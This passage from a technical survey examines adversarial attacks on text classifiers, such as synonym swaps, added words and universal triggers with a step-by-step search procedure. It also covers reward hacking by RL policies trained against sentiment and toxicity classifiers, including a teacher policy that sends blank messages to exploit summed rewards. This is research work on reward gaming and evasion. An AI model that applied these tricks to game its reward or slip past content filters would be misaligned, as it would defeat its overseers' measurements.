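5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

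Much of the attack's effect depends on the ranking in the first step. The full attack reduced BERT's accuracy on single-sentence movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, but accuracy fell only to 68.3% when the attacker chose the same share of words at random instead of by rank.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the ranking but replaced the synonym list with BERT's own predictions of which words would fit at each position. These suggestions suit the context better, but they can include opposites, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. For sentiment tasks, the researchers therefore filtered out antonyms with a dictionary. They compared their attack on BERT classifiers with TextFooler and with the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which keeps a population of edited texts and recombines the best of them:

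| Attack | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic | IMDB | 90.9% | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| BERT-Attack | Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Genetic | Yelp | 95.6% | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

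The genetic attack's IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews. A larger version of BERT was more accurate than the smaller one on ordinary IMDB reviews, at 98.2%, but hardly more accurate after BERT-Attack, at 12.4%. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so BERT-Attack typically changed nine or ten of them. Li and colleagues concluded that the classifier judges a long review by only a few words. Changing "story" to "plot" was enough to make it label one negative review positive.

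Most of these swaps work only on the classifier they were made for. Jin and colleagues gave two older kinds of network the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, and those networks labeled 84% to 85% of them correctly. In similar tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy was between 71% and 87%. The near-synonyms that a classifier misjudges therefore seem to be largely specific to that classifier, so a fair test for rediscovery has to attack the classifier that supplies the reward.

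### Added words

A comment that contains a hateful phrase is hateful even if the rest of it is friendly. Gröndahl and colleagues reasoned that classifiers misclassify such comments because they weigh the evidence for each label against the evidence for the other. The researchers added 10 to 50 common English words to the end of each hateful comment. One word-based network's F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and to 0.15 when the words came from the non-hateful part of its training data. The character-based classifiers, which had withstood the misspellings fairly well, fell from 0.75 to about 0.5.

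The common words barely affected one classifier, which went from 0.50 to 0.48. Its training data had three categories, and most of the examples that were not hate speech were merely offensive, so everyday words were poor evidence that a comment belonged to that large category. The weakness to common words seems to come more from the make-up of the training data than from the design of the network, which makes it more likely that an attacker and a policy would both find it.

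The attack in the paper's title deletes the spaces from a comment and adds the word "love". It reduced every word-based classifier to 0.01 or less, and the character-based ones to between 0.52 and 0.55. On the updated Perspective, all nine of the earlier sample comments scored between 0.15 and 0.37 after the attack, below the 0.40 limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Conversely, adding one swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. A policy could reproduce the friendly word far more easily than the missing spaces.

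### Universal triggers

The attacks on BERT described above search for new edits for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for a short string that would change the label of almost any text when placed in front of it. The best trigger $t$ minimizes the average loss for the label the attacker wants, $\tilde{\ell}$, over ordinary texts $y$:

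$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{\ell},\, f(t; y))\big]$$

Here $f(t; y)$ is the classifier's output for the text with the trigger in front, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier is confident in $\tilde{\ell}$. The search needs white-box access and extends the method of HotFlip:

1. Choose a length for the trigger. Longer triggers are more effective but easier to spot. Start with "the" repeated, and put it in front of every text.
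2. Take a batch of texts with the opposite label. For each trigger word, calculate the average gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding $e_i$.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding $e'$, estimate how the loss would change if that word took the place of the current one. The estimate is $(e' - e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$, and the words with the lowest values form a shortlist.
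4. Measure the real loss for the shortlisted words, because the estimate is only approximate. Work through the trigger from left to right, keeping the best few combinations.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

Without restrictions, such a search would return words like "amazing", so the researchers barred all the words in a sentiment dictionary. On single sentences from movie reviews, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced a neural classifier's accuracy on positive examples from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced its accuracy on negative examples from 86.6% to 23.6%. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive examples to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The classifier was an older recurrent network, not BERT. A second network, which built its representation of each word from characters, dropped from about 90% accuracy to about 52% when a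 meaningless four-character string was placed before the text.

A policy has no such ban on sentiment words, so it will usually have an easier option than the published triggers. The two sentiment triggers also differ in how likely a base model is to write them. "Comedy" is an ordinary word in movie reviews, and a policy that overused it would be repeating part of a published attack, but a policy would almost never write "zoning tapping fiennes".

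Triggers seem to transfer better than synonym swaps. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the second reduced accuracy to below 1%, for the two models used to find the trigger and for a third that was not. They traced such triggers to known biases in the training data, which all three models had learned. These biases are the kind of shared, predictive feature that Ilyas and colleagues described, so a policy is more likely to find them than to find a synonym that one classifier misjudges.

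Later work tried to make triggers read like normal language. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced effective triggers that looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which pursues the same goal for sentiment analysis, points out that simple checks can detect the older, ungrammatical triggers. Natural triggers are a better comparison for policies trained under a KL penalty.

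### Changes of style

Attacks that edit one token at a time can rarely reword a whole sentence. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead used an existing style-transfer model to rewrite entire texts in a different style, and reported advantages over earlier attacks in many respects. Roth and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model with reinforcement learning to do something similar.

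The success of an attack of this kind is harder to judge. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which deals mainly with attackers who tamper with training data, suggested that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label. If a rewrite turns a lukewarm review into a warm one, the classifier's output should change. The same doubt applies to a policy that adopts a cheerful style throughout.

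### The dispute over validity

Researchers have raised the same doubt about synonym swaps. Jin and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edited sentences were similar to the originals, and the answers averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. People also gave the edited sentence the same sentiment label as the original in 92% of cases. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences can seem similar just because they share most of their words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Half of TextFooler's edits introduced grammatical errors.

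In one TextFooler example, a review says that the filmmakers deliver a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a successful attack because BERT labeled the result negative, but most readers would also call it negative.

Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with stricter rules, set so that people on average agreed that the edits kept the meaning. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on single-sentence movie reviews. They also removed the rules one at a time. Success on IMDB went back up to 87.1% without the requirement that each new word be a very close synonym, but only to 15.0% without the grammar check.

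Under the stricter rules, success rates stayed low even with a stronger search. On single sentences, the genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's simpler method, although it used more than 160 times as many queries. The researchers concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported a compatible result for a wider range of attacks. Most fooled their targets, but often with unnatural text to which the original label no longer applied.

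The stricter standard is too strict for judging a reward, however, because a sentiment score is wrong whenever it doesn't match the text's true sentiment, even if editing has changed the text's exact meaning. Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original IMDB reviews and 100 that BERT-Attack had edited. The majority vote matched the correct label for 91% of the originals and 85% of the edited reviews. Most of the edited reviews therefore kept their original sentiment, and the classifier's new label for them was wrong. TextFooler's original rates overstate how often a careful paraphrase fools BERT, but the stricter rates leave out many awkward texts that BERT misclassifies. A policy could write any of these texts if the base model makes them probable enough.

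### Newer classifiers

Word swaps still defeat classifiers when the attack is loosely constrained. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a genetic attack that uses only the classifier's output score and chooses replacements to fit the surrounding words. In its best case, it reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, whereas BAE, an earlier BERT-based attack, reduced it to 27.6%. But it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and did not limit how far the meaning could shift, so the objections of Morris and colleagues apply to it at least as strongly.

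Google has continued to update Perspective since the early attacks. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested a later version on a new set of deliberately difficult sentences and found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. The letter-level tricks of 2017 had mostly stopped working within a year, but the updated classifier still handled meaning poorly.

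The evidence for larger language models is mixed. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that distracting sentences, synonym swaps and search-based edits barely affect Jev, a recent model that gives a calibrated confidence with each decision. Its own attacks let the attacker write the description of the situation that the model has to judge. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to write adversarial text against models that classify from instructions, without task-specific training. The attacks in both papers rely less on editing words and more on composing text, which is also what a policy does.

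Researchers have also used the same kinds of edits against reward models. Tamber and colleagues tested attacks that edit a response people had rejected, and counted an attack as successful if the edited response scored higher than the one people had preferred. An attack could succeed even if it changed the response's meaning.

Some recent tests do not search for edits that fool the classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, applies a fixed set of surface edits to its text classifier's inputs. A classifier that passes such a test may still fail against an attacker that tries many variants, such as a policy in training, which tries thousands.

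### What a policy would have to write

An attacker or a policy can cause the same misclassification in many ways. The table lists what a policy that writes freely from an opening would have to do for its output to match each family of attacks.

| Family | What it exploits | What a freely writing policy would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled and broken words | Altered words become unknown or turn into unfamiliar fragments | Write an insult or criticism and disguise it with spellings the base model rarely uses |
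| Synonym swaps | A few words decide the label, and near-synonyms have very different weights | Prefer the words this classifier overrates to others that are equally positive or equally mild |
| Added words | Friendly words offset hostile ones, whatever they refer to | Keep the negative content and add unrelated praise or affection |
| Universal triggers | Certain words are tied to a label regardless of context | Learn one phrase and repeat it after many different openings |
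| Changes of style | The score depends on how a text is phrased as well as on what it says | Adopt a different style throughout without changing the true sentiment or toxicity |

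## What policies learn from sentiment classifiers

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, it learned to add the same 24-token string to every novel excerpt. The base model was a GPT-2 with extra training on novels, and the Amazon-review classifier was a small six-layer network. They printed two continuations for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In a second run, they added a bonus for varied output. The wording varied but was still gibberish, with names such as "Liam" and "Chloe" and the fragment "prisingly" (apparently the tail of "surprisingly") scattered among "instantly" and "Love this ride". Both policies reached the same near-certain positive score.

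The string resembles the universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues found with gradients, although the policy received only scores. The policy could have used sentiment words, but its string contains hardly any open praise. "Easily" and "instantly" are common in praise of products, so the classifier may have learned from Amazon reviews that they go with high ratings. They would then be predictive but fragile features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. This is a guess, because Ziegler and colleagues did not score the words individually or attach the string to negative reviews.

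With the penalty, the sentiment runs aimed for 8 to 10 nats, and the text was readable and much less uniformly positive. One continuation of a story about a local politician ends "I love that story. You should read it again." Another just introduces three detective sergeants by name, and a third reports a kidnapping.

Ziegler and colleagues also estimated how much reward the best possible policy would earn at each KL, by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them with the optimal-policy formula. After training on two million continuations, the policy was still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at moderate KL, because the base model almost never writes the texts that dominate at higher KL. This kind of check therefore can't cover the region where the gibberish appears.

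### When the classifier is the gold score

In another experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used the same classifier in place of a human judge. They trained a separate reward model to predict the classifier's choices between continuations, then trained a 124-million-parameter policy on that reward model, with a target distance of 8 nats from the base model. When the reward model had learned from 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy scored nearly as well on the original classifier as a policy trained on it directly. Any errors in the reward model therefore had little effect on the policy's score at that distance.

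*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used a similar design with larger models, because the smaller default ones had produced low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards. The base model was GPT-2-large, and the judge was a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Such experiments treat the classifier as correct by definition. They can reveal a policy exploiting an imitation of the classifier, but they count exploiting the classifier itself as success.

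### Stock praise

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) systematically varied the KL limit. Their base model, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, read up to 64 tokens of an IMDB review and added 48. The reward was the sentiment score, from 0 to 1, of a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDB. They used PPO and their own variant, NLPO, which stops the policy from choosing words to which a recent copy of it assigns low probability. An automatic controller adjusted the KL penalty to keep the policy's KL divergence near a target. If the target applies to each token, as their formula suggests, a target of 0.1 allows about 4.8 nats for a whole continuation.

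The table gives their results. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text, so a higher value means less ordinary language.

| KL target | Sentiment, PPO | Perplexity, PPO | Sentiment, NLPO | Perplexity, NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.564 | 33.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.582 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
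| No limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.858 | 41.4 |

Without a limit, the policy wrote phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" and "worth watching", whatever the review was about. When an opening summarized a plot about a jealous wife who disappears, the PPO policy continued with praise for a different film, "a wonderful family movie with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters". After a thoughtful opening about Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, it alternated between star ratings and "I highly recommend these movies!" Across all its output, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 29% to 20%.

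The KL limit did not fully remove this habit. One continuation from an NLPO policy trained with the limit includes "A must see. Highly recommend. Highly recommend!" Training also needed few examples to produce it. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained for 64,000 steps, which is only about 1,300 continuations if a step is one token, as in their description of the task. Stock praise is common in movie reviews, so the policy would have sampled it almost immediately.

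The classifier was mostly right about these texts. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 texts per model. Average sentiment ratings rose from 3.10 for the base model to 3.58 for PPO with the KL limit and 4.36 without it, while coherence fell from 3.60 to 3.46 and then 3.16. The raters often disagreed, but the gap in sentiment is large. People also found the text from the policy trained without the KL limit positive, so its high score is not an exploit in the strict sense. The policy lost coherence and relevance, which the reward did not measure.

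They also trained reward classifiers on different amounts of data and used the classifier trained on all of it to give every policy a gold score. A PPO policy scored 0.598 when its reward classifier was trained on about 2,000 reviews and 0.605 when it was trained on 20,000. The NLPO scores were 0.599 and 0.637. The weaker classifier presumably made more errors, but with a KL limit in place the PPO policy lost very little by training against it.

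A KL limit does not guarantee ordinary text, however. Ramamurthy and colleagues' usual settings discounted the final score, so early words received less credit. When they removed the discount, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0, about as high as without a KL limit, although sentiment reached only 0.651. They described this as reward hacking and unstable training.

### The silent teacher

In the experiments so far, the policy writes the text that the classifier scores. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead have the policy play a teacher in a written conversation, and the classifier, a DistilBERT sentiment model, scores only the student's replies. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, plays the student and is also the base model for the teacher. Each reply earns a score between 0 and 1, and the conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256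 tokens.

The teacher learned to send blank messages instead of encouraging the student. The student, an unmodified Mixtral, replied in kind because it continues a conversation of blank lines with more blank lines. DistilBERT gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, half of what a delighted reply could get, but blank exchanges are so short that many more fit in the transcript. If a blank exchange uses 8 tokens and a real question with a happy answer uses 40, then 256 tokens of blank exchanges score 32 × 0.5 = 16 points, while 256 tokens of conversation score about 6.

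The teacher exploited the way the rewards add up. It did not fool the classifier, since 0.5 is a reasonable score for an empty text.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL, but could not find a workable value. Once the policy discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a set limit on total KL per conversation, and raised the limit gradually during training. Three runs had a final limit of 20 nats and four had 10, though they discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

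With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern of empty replies, then needed almost no more to continue the pattern. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used nearly the whole budget to move toward empty replies, with moderate success.

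Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo's comparisons of pairs of transcripts as a rough gold score. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of pairs.

Neither budget is loose by the standards of earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their human-preference sentiment runs, but for continuations of only 24 tokens. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the transcript to 512 tokens and kept the same total budget, the average KL per token fell by half, but empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. They concluded that developers should monitor a conversation's total KL, because a low average per token can hide a single high-KL change in behavior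 at the start.

### Why a simple pattern costs little KL

Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens, using an idealized base model that imitates a trusted person by Bayesian reasoning. The imitator gives every computer program that could predict the person's next action an initial weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits. Short programs, which describe simple behavior, start with the most weight. As the imitator observes the person, programs that predict well gain weight and the others lose it.

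The proof builds a reward-seeking double of every program:

1. Take any program that imitates the person. Choose an event $E$ that has never happened, and write a second program that copies the first until $E$ happens and pursues reward from then on.
2. The second program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can tell them apart, so the ratio of their weights does not change.
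4. When $E$ happens for the first time, the reward-seeking programs together still hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator $\xi$ must therefore give any sequence of actions $a$ at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability it has under the reward-seeking policy $\pi$.

The KL divergence then has an upper limit:

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta\ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi_0) + d$$

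$K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes an object. The objects here are the event, the reward being pursued ($U$), and the target value that the search for a good policy has to beat ($v$ multiplied by $\xi_0$, the imitator's probability for the history so far). The constant $d$ covers a small amount of connecting code. If these lengths and $d$ total 20 bits, the policy can depart from everything the person would do with a divergence of at most 13.9 nats, however long it then continues.

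The formula does not depend on the person's character. It depends on the amount of training data only because more data makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so collecting more data hardly tightens the limit.

The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy with a small KL divergence from the base model exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes an imitator that no computer could run. The experiment supports part of the argument. Mixtral, the base model, gave silence enough probability that a policy could switch to it with little KL divergence, even though real teachers rarely behave that way. At 10 nats, a typical transcript from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. Cohen and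 colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. They noted that the experiment did not confirm the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded.

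One proposed remedy is a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person, and asks for help when those models differ. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from the person is no larger than its KL divergence from this imitator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator.

For sentiment policies, a pattern adds the most to the KL penalty when it first appears. Language models predict that repeated text will keep repeating, so the second "I highly recommend these movies!" should add much less than the first. The same applies to less natural exploits. A trigger with a one-in-a-million base probability adds 13.8 nats the first time, but ten copies in a row would add far less than 138. In long outputs, a KL penalty may therefore protect less against repeated tricks than the penalty for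 a single use suggests.

### Word lists as rewards

VADER scores sentiment with a published list of words that people rated from −4 to +4. Anyone can look up the highest-rated words and use them to inflate the score. Training a policy to maximize VADER's score would show whether it finds this known exploit.

Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, trained the same models on DistilBERT's score and on VADER's. Rewards rose steadily under both scorers for the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia 410M. A 13-billion-parameter Code Llama improved under neither, and they suspected a software incompatibility. Removing the KL penalty from the DistilBERT runs made learning faster and the final reward higher, but they warned that the language might have become worse. For this task they published training curves but none of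 the text the policies generated. They did not score the VADER-trained policy with DistilBERT or the DistilBERT-trained policy with VADER, although either check would have given them a gold score with little extra work.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used a cruder version of the word list, with a KL coefficient of 0.5:

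$$r(s) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w),\; -10,\; +10\Big)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the rating of word $w$. The sum doesn't depend on what a word refers to, so praise for an unrelated film counts in full, and every further positive word adds to it. Marks and colleagues capped the total because PPO training collapsed without a cap. With the cap, 13 words of the highest rating earn the maximum reward. The collapse fits the earlier theory, in which unbounded rewards give extreme texts the greatest advantage, but it could also have come from the unstable updates that very large rewards tend to cause.

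### What changes inside the policy

Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, examined the policy's internals. They started with a GPT-2 trained on IMDB reviews and used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward, with a KL penalty. PPO raised the mean sentiment on unseen openings from 0.27 to 0.80, yet almost all the weights that changed had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old values (1 means the direction is identical).

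Anand and Getzen then examined the parts of the network that promote negative words such as "useless" and "horrendous". Training had barely changed these parts, but the network as a whole promoted negative words less. When they multiplied the activity of the most negative parts by ten, mean sentiment fell from 0.80 to 0.43. By "hacking" they mean this reversal of the policy's training, not a way of fooling the classifier. They also tried rewarding changes to the negative weights, but found no setting that removed the negative material without damaging the language.

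The results suggest that training changed how often GPT-2 writes things it could already write. This agrees with the prediction that policies mostly amplify exploits the base model already produces, but rarely. The evidence is indirect, though, because a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior, as it did here.

### One subject for every opening

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus on the forum LessWrong, recounts a well-known story heard from Paul Christiano, a co-author of Ziegler's paper. OpenAI researchers reportedly trained a GPT model too far against a positive-sentiment reward by accident, and whatever opening they gave it, the text ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story and began a new one about a wedding. The story is a second-hand anecdote, with no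 published base model, KL value or set of outputs to check.

Ziegler and colleagues documented a similar case. While they were training a policy on human judgments of sentiment, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Together, these reversals trained the policy to produce the lowest-rated text while still writing natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished.

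In both cases, a fluent policy settled on one subject that receives an extreme reward, and the rating was correct. People find weddings happy, and the labelers were told to rate explicit text low. An attacker could not use either approach, because replacing a bad review with text about a wedding changes its meaning.

### Which attacks reappear

The table compares each policy's output with the published attack that resembles it most.

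| Experiment | What the policy wrote | Closest attack family | Level of match | Was the score wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, no penalty | One string after every opening | Universal triggers | Same kind of trick | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with penalty | Review phrases inside a novel | Changes of style | Same kind, loosely | Probably not |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues, no limit | Recommendations, praise for other films | Added words | Same kind of trick | Mostly not, by human ratings |
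| Cohen and colleagues | Nothing | None | None | No |
| Wedding-party anecdote | Weddings | None | None | Apparently not |

The only exact match in wording is "love", which Gröndahl and colleagues added to hateful comments and Ziegler's policies wrote both with and without the penalty. Since "love" is a positive word anyway, the match is almost no evidence of rediscovery.

The match between stock praise and added-word attacks is also weaker than it looks. An added-word attack leaves the hostile content in place and adds enough friendly words to outweigh it. Ramamurthy and colleagues printed continuations for three openings, none of them negative, so their examples cannot show whether the classifier would accept a damning review that ends in "Highly recommended!!" The IMDB data contain plenty of negative openings that could be used to test this.

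Gibberish and synonym swaps plausibly exploit the same weakness. A classifier that is almost certain about "easily easily easily" must be relying much more on individual words than on the text's meaning, and synonym swaps exploit that reliance too. Repairing the classifier against one and checking whether the other still works would test this, but Ziegler and colleagues had no reason to try.

Two attack families are missing. No printed text misspells a word to disguise it; the fragment "prisingly" is a broken word, but it doesn't disguise anything. There is also no sign that policies prefer the synonyms attackers swap in, although a reader could not spot this in a handful of samples. Detecting it would require comparing word counts from before and after training with a list of swaps that fool the same classifier. Ramamurthy and colleagues counted how many different words their policies used,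 but did not report which words became more common.

The absence of these tricks from the published samples is weak evidence for the prediction that policies avoid them. Ziegler and colleagues printed a dozen continuations from policies without a penalty, and Ramamurthy and colleagues printed one per policy for each of three openings. A trick that appeared in one text out of a hundred would probably not show up in either set. Neither group ran a published attack on its reward classifier, nor did Cohen and colleagues or Padula and Soemers. No replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a current language model against a sentiment classifier and published enough output to search for known attacks.

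## What policies learn from toxicity classifiers

Researchers use toxicity classifiers as rewards for two opposite purposes. To make a language model more polite, they reward it for text with low toxicity scores. To find out how a chatbot can fail, they train another language model to write prompts for it and reward that model when the chatbot's replies score as toxic. A policy rewarded for low scores can earn reward through toxic text that the classifier misses, while one rewarded for high scores can earn it through harmless text that the classifier flags as toxic.

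### Rewarding low scores

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced Quark, a reinforcement learning method, and used it to train GPT-2-large to continue web text politely, with Perspective's score as the reward. In each round, the policy writes continuations, and Quark sorts everything collected so far into five groups by score. The policy then learns to imitate each group when it sees that group's marker, while a KL penalty keeps it near the base model. At test time, it receives the marker for the least toxic group. For comparison, they trained another policy with PPO.

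The test used 10,000 harmless openings, with 25 continuations of each. For 52.0% of the openings, the base model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%. The language stayed fairly ordinary, with perplexity rising from 11.3 to 14.3 for PPO and to 12.5 for Quark.

Perspective supplied both the reward and the test result, so these numbers would look the same if the policy had learned to write toxic text that Perspective misses. Lu and colleagues therefore had people compare pairs of continuations. The raters judged Quark's continuation less toxic than the base model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, so the improvement over the base model was at least partly real. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of comparisons. The improvement over the base model looks smaller in this test because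 each rater saw only one continuation per model, and a 52% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts can correspond to as little as 3% per attempt.

However, comparing random pairs would rarely reveal a disguised insult. To look for one, people would have to read texts that Perspective scored as harmless and mark the ones it got wrong. There is also little reason to expect many disguised insults, because the openings were harmless and the reward didn't favor keeping an insult.

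Lu and colleagues also trained only on the best-scoring group. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 79% to 43%. Removing the KL penalty had much less effect, with toxic continuations for 3.1% of openings and a perplexity of 13.3.

### What the classifier still flags

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied the gap between classifier and human ratings in more detail, without reinforcement learning, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from a collection of web text and trained new 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Some models also had an output filter, which drew up to four samples and returned the first that a separate BERT classifier classified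 as harmless. A third method, PPLM, steers the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter cut the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 1%. At least three people rated each of 300 texts per method. Their average toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, so there is no sign that toxicity moved into text that Perspective misses. But these methods search far less than a policy does.

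After strong filtering, people judged most continuations that still had a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. One, from a model with both filters, advertised lessons in "double bass and a bassoon" and scored 0.95. Another reviewed a music program called Idiot B+ and scored 0.81. For toxic openings, the correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores above 0.75 fell from 0.65 in the unfiltered model to 0.13 under the strictest training filter.

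Much of the real toxicity was gone, so false positives made up a larger share of what Perspective still flagged. A policy at this stage can increase its reward further mainly by avoiding harmless text that the classifier scores as toxic. For a similar reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that even lower automatic scores would mean human readers found the text less toxic.

### Avoiding whole subjects

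The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 examples and judged 32% false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear, so the word is weak evidence of toxicity.

A KL penalty hardly discourages a policy from dropping such a subject. Suppose the base model writes about a subject with probability $q$, and the policy never does but keeps everything else in proportion. Each remaining text becomes $1/(1-q)$ times as probable, so the divergence is

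$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = -\ln(1-q)$$

For a subject that appears in 0.7% of texts, this comes to 0.007 nats, compared with 11.5 nats for the disguised spelling in the earlier example. Quark measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which does penalize omissions. But cutting the subject to a hundredth of its former frequency would add only about 0.025 nats, measured over whole texts.

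The reward for avoidance can easily exceed this. Suppose harmless text on the subject receives a reward of 0.6 and other harmless text receives 0.95. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal-policy formula multiplies the subject's relative frequency by $e^{-3.5}$, or about 0.03.

Measurements of average language quality will not reveal the loss either. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$ raises the average language-modeling loss by at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)/n$ per token on an $n$-token text. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a filter could reject nearly all text about female actors and still add at most 0.18 nats per token on a 100-token text.

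Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification changes a model's perplexity on harmless tweets. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2-medium, none of them reinforcement learning. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The base model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. GeDi, which uses a second language model to steer the first, raised this ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

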